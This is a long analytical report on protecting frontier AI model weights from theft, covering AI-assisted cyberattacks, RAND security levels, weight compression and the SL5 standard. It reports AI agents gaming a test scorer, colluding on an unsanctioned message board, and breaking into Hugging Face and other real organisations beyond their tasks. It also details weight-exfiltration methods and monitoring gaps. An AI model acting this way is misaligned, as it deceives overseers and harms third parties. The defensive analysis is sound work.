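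The known cases make a hidden theft more plausible. Google discovered most of Ding's uploads only after he had drawn attention to himself, and Anthropic needed a tip to discover its incident. OpenAI knew about its intruder, but the public learned of the breach from journalists more than a year later. In 2026, Anthropic also discovered that a setting had switched off both the biological-weapons filters and the logging of flagged requests on its feedback platforms for eleven months. It wrote that this raised the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

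None of these cases was a theft of weights, which should be harder to take unnoticed. Ding's 2,000 pages would fit in one or two email attachments, while a frontier model may fill a terabyte or more. Developers also have more reason to watch the servers that hold a model than the notes app on an engineer's laptop. A large theft would probably also involve many people on the attacker's side over several years, and any of them might reveal it.

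The lack of public reports of a theft should reassure a developer more if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that some state has stolen a frontier model's weights. If such a theft would have had a 90% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of reports should reduce the estimate to about 2%. If the chance was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but the 90% chance roughly fits a criminal gang, which has to contact a buyer or threaten the developer to make money, while the 10% chance is closer to that for an intelligence service. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen a frontier model, but poor evidence that states have not.

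Failed attempts could provide better evidence. If states have been trying hard to reach weights, developers that look carefully should find some intrusions that got partway, such as someone using a stolen administrator's account to map the servers holding the weights. Finding very few would suggest that states haven't been trying hard, provided the developer could have noticed such intrusions. A developer could test its ability to detect them by hiring an outside team to attempt the same theft and seeing how often its staff caught the team.

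Old records could also settle some cases. Google reconstructed Ding's uploads because it still had logs of his network activity from the year before. Outside investigators could check past transfers from the servers that hold weights, if the developer has kept the logs and trusts someone else to read them.

A stolen model might be recognizable from its answers, but a model distilled from the original may also sound like it and even call itself by the same name, so neither sign proves theft. The secret phrase that Banerjee proposed would be a better test, because a company that copied only the original's answers would probably not have sent the phrase and recorded the response. The test would work only if the thief let outsiders use the model.

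Governments may know more about attacks on AI developers than the developers do. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies lack access to classified intelligence about threats, and RAND's experts knew of many state attacks that had never become public. An intelligence agency that had seen a rival government running an American model could say whether weights had been stolen, though it might not want to reveal how it knew.

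If developers block the intermediaries used for distillation, or keep their best models for internal use, any state that had been relying on distillation would have to do without the abilities it provided or try to break in. A rise in attempts to steal the weights soon afterwards would suggest that states had made fewer attempts while they had easier options.

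## Does AI erase the line between low-effort and skilled attacks?

Skilled labour has so far limited how many victims an attacker can study individually. Suppose a good intruder needs two weeks to study one company's network and find a way in. A gang of ten could give about 260 companies a year that much attention, so most gangs do better by scanning the internet for easy openings. If AI can do the studying, the main limit becomes the cost of computing, and an attacker could give thousands of companies the same individual attention.

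That would make being harder to break into than other companies less of a protection, because an attacker who can keep trying with almost no effort has little reason to move on. Opportunistic and targeted attackers would still choose their victims differently, but both would be persistent. So far, AI has done this for some attacks on software, and much less for attacks that need inside help, money or physical access.

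### What criminals and spies have done with AI

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models attackers use. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It assesses "uplift", meaning how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, by looking at speed, scale and depth. These assessments are investigators' judgements, because the same attack can't be rerun without AI. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical.

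In one criminal case, AI agents (models that choose and carry out steps by themselves) did nearly all the work for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers and, in about 34 hours, collected login tokens for more than 40 companies. The people directing the agents often didn't understand the networks they had entered, and left the AI to find what was valuable.

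The main state-linked case was a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, the group that read Microsoft executives' email. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and focused particularly on military drones. Its AI agents tested its malicious software against security products and rewrote any that was detected until it no longer was. Defenders normally slow spies down by learning to recognise their tools, because building new ones takes work, but in this case the AI agents made it take very little.

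Both groups used AI for much of the same work. It made the criminal ShinyHunters affiliates more thorough and the Russian spies faster, but it didn't change what either group wanted, and they still chose victims differently. The affiliates mostly began with whatever keys they could find. The Russian group wanted particular people, and even broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach certain guests.

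A third case comes closer to merging the two kinds of attack. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel-booking companies stole keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, adapting one method to each. The attacker said the goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen routes to it, all of which failed.

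This campaign was broad, persistent and aimed at something specific. It is also evidence that some criminals want access to the best models, even if they would struggle to sell the weights.

Attackers may not pay for the AI either. They used one of the keys stolen in the ShinyHunters case to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Using a stolen key also makes the activity look like its owner's. But an attacker who uses a company's hosted model leaves records with that company, which is how Anthropic found these cases.

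### A wider sample of misuse

An earlier study covers many more attackers in less detail. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company rated 33% of accounts from the first six months as medium risk or higher, and 56% of those from the second. On average, the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques and the most skilled about 20.

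*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the longer version of the study, explains that each rating combines the attacker's profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or possible impact. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. A sophisticated break-in is therefore weaker evidence of a skilled attacker than it used to be.

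However, the score measures how worrying the misuse looks, not whether an attack would work. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. About two-thirds of the accounts used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which is probably the ability someone trying to reach model weights would need most.

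A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the highest possible score, 100. The attackers manipulated Claude Code into attacking organisations around the world. They got into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries, and Claude needed human input at only a few key moments. The campaign used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers used at least as many. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built software that let the AI carry out one stage after another.

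That advantage didn't last long. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, using the same approach. Anyone can now download free programs that reproduce much of the necessary software.

### How well can models break in by themselves?

The attackers in Anthropic's cases mostly used models that were not the strongest available. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what stronger models can do by having them attack simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges".

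In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both ranges simulated small, undefended networks, and the model started with access to them.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test. The Zero Energy range has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded without human help in every run they finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

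GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. RAND's OC2 attacker, a lone professional, can spend up to $10,000 on an operation, enough for 200 attempts at that price.

A real attack would be harder, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A spy also needs to stay hidden after getting in, and completing an unmonitored range in five hours is little evidence that the model could. Still, the network had no planted weakness, so the result is stronger evidence of real hacking ability than the tests in May were.

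AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, its estimate had been 8 months. At the newer rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the older one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since done significantly better than the faster trend.

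Attackers can also use downloadable models, whose makers cannot block misuse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2's safeguards also did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software flaws.

AISI put the lag between recent downloadable models and the best closed ones at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, attackers could have a downloadable model as capable as the Astra models by the middle of 2027. But AISI warned that its comparison doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the jumps that began with Mythos Preview, so catching up may take longer.

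### Attacks that nobody ordered

In all of Anthropic's misuse cases, a person wanted the attack to happen, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without being told to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened.

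They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Over 90% of the agents already active on the board when the attack began joined it quickly.

The agents wanted to get a passing score. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents working on these looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and hoped that records on Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI had not implemented that check. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because the research might help the other agents.

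The attack had serious consequences for two companies. OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level control of a group of connected machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the security firm Elastic's summary of Hugging Face's findings, the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking tests in five datasets.

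Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. OpenAI said customer data was unaffected, and it stopped using the research model that had driven most of the activity. METR's investigation did not cover the damage to OpenAI's systems, so outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of it.

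OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible. A monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity on 27 June, but staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The incident fits neither threat model well. The agents picked Hugging Face for a reason and kept going for days, which makes the attack look targeted. But no person or government had chosen the victim, and Hugging Face could not have predicted the attack by asking who might want its data. For OpenAI, the agents were more like insiders, because they began with legitimate access to its systems. Limiting what each agent could reach might have helped, though checking employees' backgrounds would not have.

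Other agents have behaved more like opportunists. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. One model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and got into a real company through basic weaknesses. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

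In AISI's own incident the same month, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no real-world harm.

All these incidents happened in hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. But a developer has to test its models without the usual safeguards to learn what they can do, and may do so before anyone understands a new model well. The problem may not fade with newer models. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often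 than earlier OpenAI models.

### What AI does not give an attacker

Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face spotted the July intrusion with a system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine alerts. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. The hosted models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, one of the downloadable models that worry defenders, on its own machines.

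It's hard to say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A defender can search its own code and settings with full access, which an outside attacker lacks. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it, and organisations were already taking a median of 43 days to fix known flaws completely. AI will help developers that can test and install fixes quickly much more than those that only record the flaws.

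Ordinary security measures still work against AI agents. In Anthropic's incidents, the Claude models exploited weak passwords and pages that should not have been public, rather than complex flaws. AISI credited human review and good security practice with preventing the worst outcomes in its incident, though it said some attempts nearly succeeded. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that limited permissions, separated systems and strong logins matter as much as ever, but that no single control is enough. Agents can search for gaps without getting tired, so they are more likely to find a single wrong setting.

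Several security experts think AI companies exaggerate the danger. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, who argued that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, a former head of NCSC, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objected that the warning did not explain how the agents would do this or evade law enforcement.

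These objections are reasonable, but they mostly concern predictions of an AI takeover, and attacks could become far easier without one. Hartman's argument is more relevant to a developer's security, but it depends on companies applying the controls. In June, OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert, but the test continued.

AI's clearest limit is that software skill can't replace every kind of access. If a developer keeps weights on an isolated network, an agent on the internet can't reach them, however many attempts it makes. Somebody has to carry something in, tamper with equipment before it arrives, or persuade an employee to help. These methods take time, and a failed attempt may alert the developer. AI can help plan such an operation or write convincing messages, but it can't supply an employee the developer already trusts. The criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model had AI help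 and a clear goal, but every method they tried failed.

### Which parts of RAND's scale change?

RAND's 2024 scores are for an average company with weak security. AI plausibly changes some of them much more than others. The last column below is an inference from the cases above, not RAND's scoring.

| Attack vector | Chance of success for an OC2 attacker in 2024 | Plausible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
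| Exploiting a known, unpatched flaw | 60–80% | Small increase per victim, but many more victims at once |
| Finding and exploiting a zero-day | 20–40% | Large increase |
| Compromising outside code that the developer uses | 20–40% | Moderate to large increase |
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | Up to 20% | Small increase |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Small increase, perhaps larger for remote jobs |
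| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | Almost none |

AI probably changes access to zero-days the most. Anthropic described a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The attack worked on at least four sites. A group that included two Chinese undergraduates had AI agents search security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Not all of them would necessarily work on a real target, but an OC2 attacker could barely have afforded to buy one.

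AI's effect on supply-chain attacks on code is less certain. AI can write malicious code, invent identities and keep up a conversation with a project's maintainers, as the agent in AISI's test did. But that attempt failed because a person carefully reviewed the code. Attackers who steal a maintainer's keys don't have to persuade anyone, so AI may help them more by searching for exposed keys.

AI's effect on attacks that use known flaws is easy to underestimate because the scores were already high. An attacker with a good chance against any one unpatched company could still pursue only a few of them past the first step. With AI agents, the attacker could follow up every opening and give even a developer's forgotten test server the attention that skilled intruders once reserved for valuable targets.

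The boundary between OC2 and OC3 therefore becomes less useful for attacks on software, because AI can do some of the work that a lone professional would otherwise need a gang to do. AI helps a lone professional much less with bribing employees, which a gang is better able to do. OC3 also includes insiders, and AI does not give outsiders the access that insiders have.

The line between gangs and states should remain clearer, because the methods that set states apart include physical operations and years of preparation. But states can use AI too, and if a shortage of skilled hackers limits how many OC4 operations they can run each year, AI could raise that number considerably. States could then pursue AI developers that were previously too low a priority.

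## Which defences stop which attackers, and what do the strongest cost?

Most defences for model weights work against more than one kind of attacker. The few that are useful almost only against state attackers are mainly features of buildings and chips, so a developer has to order them years before it needs them.

### Ten controls at one developer

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten controls that protect the weights of the company's more capable models. Anthropic intends them to stop most non-state attackers, and treats capable states and insiders with access to the weights as out of scope. The report does not rate the controls individually, so the entries below are inferences from how each control works.

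| Control | Opportunistic intruder | Skilled criminal group | Insider | State attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys for logging in | Makes stolen passwords useless | Defeats fake login pages | No effect | Forces it to find another way in |
| Approved devices only | Blocks logins from outside computers | Must take over a company laptop | Little effect | Can probably take over a laptop |
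| Approved network locations only | Makes stolen credentials useless elsewhere | Must work from inside the network | Little effect | Must work from inside the network |
| Hourly logins for powerful accounts | Stolen access soon expires | Must work fast or steal access again | No effect | Small delay |
| Approved software only | Blocks most malware | Must misuse approved programs | Blocks unapproved copying tools | May have a zero-day in an approved program |
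| Separate networks | Contains the break-in | Slows the search for weights | Limits each person's reach | Needs more zero-days |
| Second employee's approval | One stolen account isn't enough | Needs a second account or a careless approver | Needs an accomplice or a careless approver | Can recruit or hack two people |
| Limits on where weights can be stored | Rarely relevant | Blocks copying to an outside cloud account | Blocks the easiest way out | Must first defeat the restriction |
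| Limits on outgoing data | Rarely relevant | Gives staff time to notice | Slows network copying, but not a carried drive | Gives staff time, but a state can be patient |
| Central monitoring | Catches noisy intruders | Useful if staff react quickly | May spot unusual access | Weak against someone who acts like an employee |

The first four controls make stolen logins less useful. A hardware security key is a small device that proves who the user is, and it works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing an attacker can reuse. Someone who bought an employee's password from a broker would also need the employee's security key, an Anthropic-managed laptop and a connection from an approved location.

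These rules would have stopped Midnight Blizzard from guessing the password to Microsoft's test account if they had covered that account. A company is most likely to miss old and forgotten accounts. A skilled attacker can also get around all four controls by taking over an approved laptop and acting through it while its owner is logged in.

Anthropic therefore allows only software it has approved to run on employees' devices, which blocks ordinary malware however it arrives. The rule is probably weaker against poisoned packages like those that reached OpenAI in 2026, because programmers need tools that run other people's code, and a malicious package may be able to run inside an approved tool. Anthropic also describes the rule as covering employees' devices, whereas the poisoned version of Axios ran on one of OpenAI's build systems.

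An intruder who controls a laptop still has to reach the weights. Anthropic separates its networks by sensitivity, and a second employee has to approve each request for access to the weights. This approval rule is the most effective control against insiders, who already have legitimate access to the building and equipment. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 64%, but the chance that at least two are dishonest is only 26%, and those two would also have to find each other.

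This protection is much weaker if honest colleagues approve requests without checking them. Anthropic has noticed this problem with Claude Code. Its employees often have to approve the tool's commands before they run, and the company thinks this review is weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. People probably stop paying attention because almost all the commands are harmless. A colleague who approves routine access requests every day could easily do the same.

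Two controls make it harder to copy the weights out. One prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's control. This should block the method Ding used to take documents from Google, which was to upload them to a personal cloud account. The other limits how fast data can leave.

Monitoring supports the other defences, because delaying an attack helps only if somebody notices it. The difficulty is the number of alerts. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, which looks for misbehaviour by the model, flags around 10,000 items a week. Software filters and summarises them, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. If monitoring for human intruders produces a similar number of alerts, a patient attacker who behaves like an employee has a fair chance of going unnoticed.

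Several of these controls also protect against ordinary crime, because an attacker who wants to hijack processors or resell access needs a working login, just like one who wants the weights.

### How much time does a limit on outgoing data buy?

The time it takes to steal a file over a network is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which takes about 44 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. If the thief first shrinks the file to a sixteenth of its size, the slower transfer takes just under 12 days.

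That difference matters because a slower theft gives developers more time to discover the intruder. In Mandiant's data, the median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days before discovery. If that figure applied to AI developers, a thief who needed 12 days would probably finish before being discovered, while one who needed 185 days probably would not.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a thief could shrink a model. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed models to work well immediately. A thief can compress a model much further because they can repair the damage afterwards with some extra training.

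The researchers tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that anyone can download. They cut its storage from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After the repair, it scored 54.9% on a standard multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% before compression. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

Brown and colleagues describe this as sixteenfold compression, although their figures give about fourteenfold. Compression also worked less well on the larger model they tested, Qwen2-7B, whose score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at about fivefold compression and to 48.5% at about elevenfold. That model received only a twentieth as much repair training, so these results don't show that larger models are harder to compress.

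The researchers suspect that larger models are easier to compress. When they compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, its weights stayed close to the originals, but they did not fully test whether the model still worked. Sixteenfold is a reasonable planning assumption, but nobody has published a test on a frontier model. If a developer already stores its model at 8 bits per weight, half of that reduction has already been made, so its two-terabyte file would shrink only about eightfold and the slow transfer would take 23 days.

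RAND partly anticipated this in 2024, when it advised developers to set limits as though their weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, and preferably even smaller.

Compression also makes detection less likely. If a developer has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the chance that a theft lasting T days goes unnoticed is (1 − p)^T. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 185 days succeeds about 16% of the time, and one who needs 12 days succeeds about 89% of the time. To cut the faster thief's chance of success to 16%, the developer would have to raise its daily chance of detection to about 15%.

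Servers that answer customers have to send data out, so a developer can lower the limit on their outgoing data only so far. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who hides pieces of a GPT-4-sized model in ordinary answers to as many as 200,000 fake accounts. On their assumptions, if the service sent only text, the theft would take about 16 years, or about six months with 32-fold compression. If the service also sent images, it would take about four months, or about four days with the same compression. They suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send finished images, audio and video to users, so that the language model's servers can have a much lower limit.

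Researchers inside the company need more freedom than customers do. In an example from RAND, up to 50 researchers can run any code on the weights, but each can take out only one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to take out a one-terabyte model, or about five years if it were compressed sixteenfold. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take out the compressed copy in five or six weeks. The quota is therefore a strong defence against one dishonest employee but much weaker against a state that has broken into many accounts.

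RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. Their effectiveness depends partly on the model, because they work only while the weights are much bigger than all the other data that has to leave the building. They would not protect a small model with dangerous abilities.

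Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the weights themselves:

- They trained a model to resist compression. This made compression only 3–10% more costly, which would add about a day to a 12-day transfer.
- They regularly rearranged the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. A thief could undo this cheaply for a single layer of the model, but recovering the whole model looked much harder.
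- They hid a watermark in the weights that records when and where each copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

The researchers prefer the watermark because it is cheap and fairly robust. If a gang published the stolen file or an insider sold it, the developer could use the watermark to tell which copy had leaked. The watermark doesn't prevent theft, and the developer needs the stolen file to read it. Like Banerjee's secret phrase, it therefore can't expose a copy that a state keeps to itself.

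### What SL5 adds

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, sets out what it would take to resist OC5 attacks, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The non-profit SL5 Task Force wrote it with help from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. It covers the measures that take longest to prepare, and is meant to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

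The draft's main example is a developer that has nearly automated its own AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This makes the draft's central measure, a network with no outside connections, much easier to accept. No customer could use a model on that network, so a developer that wanted to sell access to it would have to keep another copy elsewhere with weaker protection.

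Within the isolated network, the weights sit in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and signed, and researchers can't work in them interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so the limit should hold even if an intruder controls the software.

Each enclave has to fit in one facility. If something is too large for the data limit, staff would move it between enclaves on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres.

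The AI chips would have to protect the weights from the computers they are attached to. Each chip would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally and encrypt the results before the host computer could read them. Chips would also encrypt what they send one another, refuse unsigned code and resist physical tampering. An attacker who took over the host computer would then see only encrypted data.

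The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. They would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes required them. Shielding would stop spies from recovering data from the computers' electromagnetic emissions. Pairs of interlocking doors would stop anyone from following an employee inside.

The draft sorts staff into five levels of vetting. Only people at the top level could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The company would repeat their background checks every 13 months and restrict which jobs they could take after leaving.

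Every supplier in the chain would have to meet the same standards. The developer would inspect important parts, with X-rays if necessary. It would protect links between buildings with two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. It would also screen all incoming data, including training text, for material designed to corrupt a model.

### Which measures help only against states?

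Much of this would also stop weaker attackers. The following grouping is an inference from RAND's feasibility scores and the purpose of each measure.

| Attackers it helps against | Measures |
|---|---|
| All outsiders, from opportunists to states | Hardware keys, approved devices and software, separate networks, monitoring, quick patching |
| Mainly gangs, insiders and states | Second approvals, storage restrictions, limits on outgoing data, weight enclaves, staff vetting, chips that hide data from the host computer |
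| Almost only states | Electromagnetic shielding, guarded cable routes, paired encryption devices, X-ray inspection of parts, chips that resist physical tampering |

A developer worried only about opportunists would need little beyond the defences in the first row. Those in the second row are worth having even if no state ever attacks, because a bribed employee or a well-funded gang could also reach the weights. Only the case for the third row depends on the threat from states, since hardly anyone else could tamper with a chip in the factory or read a server's emissions from outside the building.

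A developer may also want some of the stronger measures to guard against its own models. OpenAI's agents could not have broken into Hugging Face from a network with no outside connections. The draft treats misaligned AI as a distinct kind of insider. It says most of the defences against states should also work against misaligned AI, but leaves specific measures to later versions. It also suggests that an advanced model could send covert messages by varying a machine's electromagnetic emissions, but this is speculative and a weak reason to pay for shielding today.

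### What does not exist yet

The clearest gap is the lack of suitable chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can hide some data from the host computer, but they rely on the host's processor for part of that protection, and the commercial designs assume that nobody will physically attack the hardware. No current product prevents an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, addresses some of these problems. A chip maker has to include such features before it finalises a design, so a developer can't add them to chips it already owns.

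No one can reliably detect malicious training data either. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires screening anyway, but notes that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A state that could get poisoned text past the screening might influence a model without entering the building.

Private companies can't search government records as official security clearance checks do, however much they spend on vetting. The task force doubts that private checks alone would be enough against a major intelligence service. It is also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against a state, and it has not yet set specific limits on outgoing data.

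Security experts consider better hardware important but don't rate it among the most cost-effective priorities. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank priorities for AI security. Confidential computing, which protects weights while a model runs, came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights came eighth. Neither was among the six priorities the experts rated most cost-effective, which included shared guidance, incident response plans and standards for testing defences. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells such tests, but the rankings came from the experts they consulted.

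### How much would it cost, and how long would it take?

Public estimates of what the strongest defences would require are rough. RAND found that protection against states would reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels would, and its experts disagreed widely about how much. It said in 2024 that some of the work for SL5 might take years. SecurityWeek gave a figure of five years for measures such as secure hardware and fully isolated networks, which would mean they would be ready in about 2029.

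Nevo has proposed a faster route through a two-to-three-year national programme led by the White House. It would improve hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings, and government teams would attack AI systems every quarter to find weaknesses. The government would first study whether it could convert existing sites, then build small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these facilities could also secure a model found to be dangerous after training.

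Full-scale SL5 data centres would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories. Nevo gives no breakdown of the cost. Nevo also led RAND's study, so the estimate isn't independent support for RAND's view.

The case for public money is that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer would not lose profits in peacetime. If only one company paid for strong security, it would also fall behind its competitors. Nevo's programme would reduce that disadvantage by preparing the tools without requiring anyone to use them immediately.

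The SL5 Task Force similarly wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. According to MATS, a research training programme, the task force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

Lost research time may be a bigger obstacle than construction. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, argued in 2025 that dividing information as strictly as US intelligence agencies do would make AI companies unacceptably slow. Official clearances take too long for companies that hire quickly, and many technical staff are not US citizens. Moving engineers to a remote data centre would avoid some of the risky connections, but few would agree to go.

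Anthropic's security roadmap shows how these trade-offs affect a company's decisions. In spring 2026, Anthropic began a project to design a highly secure research environment. In May, it postponed the first phase from the middle of that month to the end of September and moved the staff to a broad programme of security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety in the near term. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

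By October the company had a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security. It had tested tasks in isolated environments to measure lost productivity, listed the controls it would need, and started introducing them. It also planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

The prototype is evidence that at least some frontier AI work can continue on an isolated network. It doesn't settle the doubts from May, because Anthropic gave the matching physical security a lower priority and published no figure for the lost productivity. Without that figure, other developers have to rely on experts' guesses.

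The roadmap sets July 2027 as the target for completing most of the broader improvements, which now include physical security at data centres. But Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. That is close to the situation the task force designed SL5 for, and it could arrive at least a year before any developer is ready. A company would then have to rely on controls like Anthropic's ten and on whatever isolation it had already built.

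## Which attackers do developers and laws plan for now?

Frontier developers that name the attackers they plan for mostly name criminals and other non-state groups. None of the five developers compared below promises that it can already withstand a foreign intelligence service that specifically targets it. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have told large developers to address the security of their weights, but let each company decide how strong an attacker to prepare for.

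### What five companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 company policies that cover the security of model weights. These policies vary a lot in how precisely they describe the threat.

xAI was the most direct. In August 2025 it set itself the standard of preventing theft by a motivated non-state actor. Google DeepMind, in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, instead recommended a RAND level for each dangerous capability. It recommended SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. Because RAND designed SL2 to stop opportunistic professionals, Google was on paper planning for opportunists until its models became good at AI research.

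OpenAI and Meta described protections without describing the attackers they were meant to stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" capability level, and lists areas to cover, such as access management and the software supply chain. In its framework of February 2025, Meta promised to limit access to dangerous models and protect them from hacking. For the most dangerous ones, it promised this only as far as it was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

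| Company | Version | Attackers it plans for | Attackers it excludes | Use of RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026, with risk reports from February and August | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies, insiders with little access | Targeted state operations, about ten state-backed groups, insiders who can reach systems that process the weights | SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
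| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Depends on the level it recommends | None stated | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities |
| Meta | February 2025 | Not named | None stated | None |
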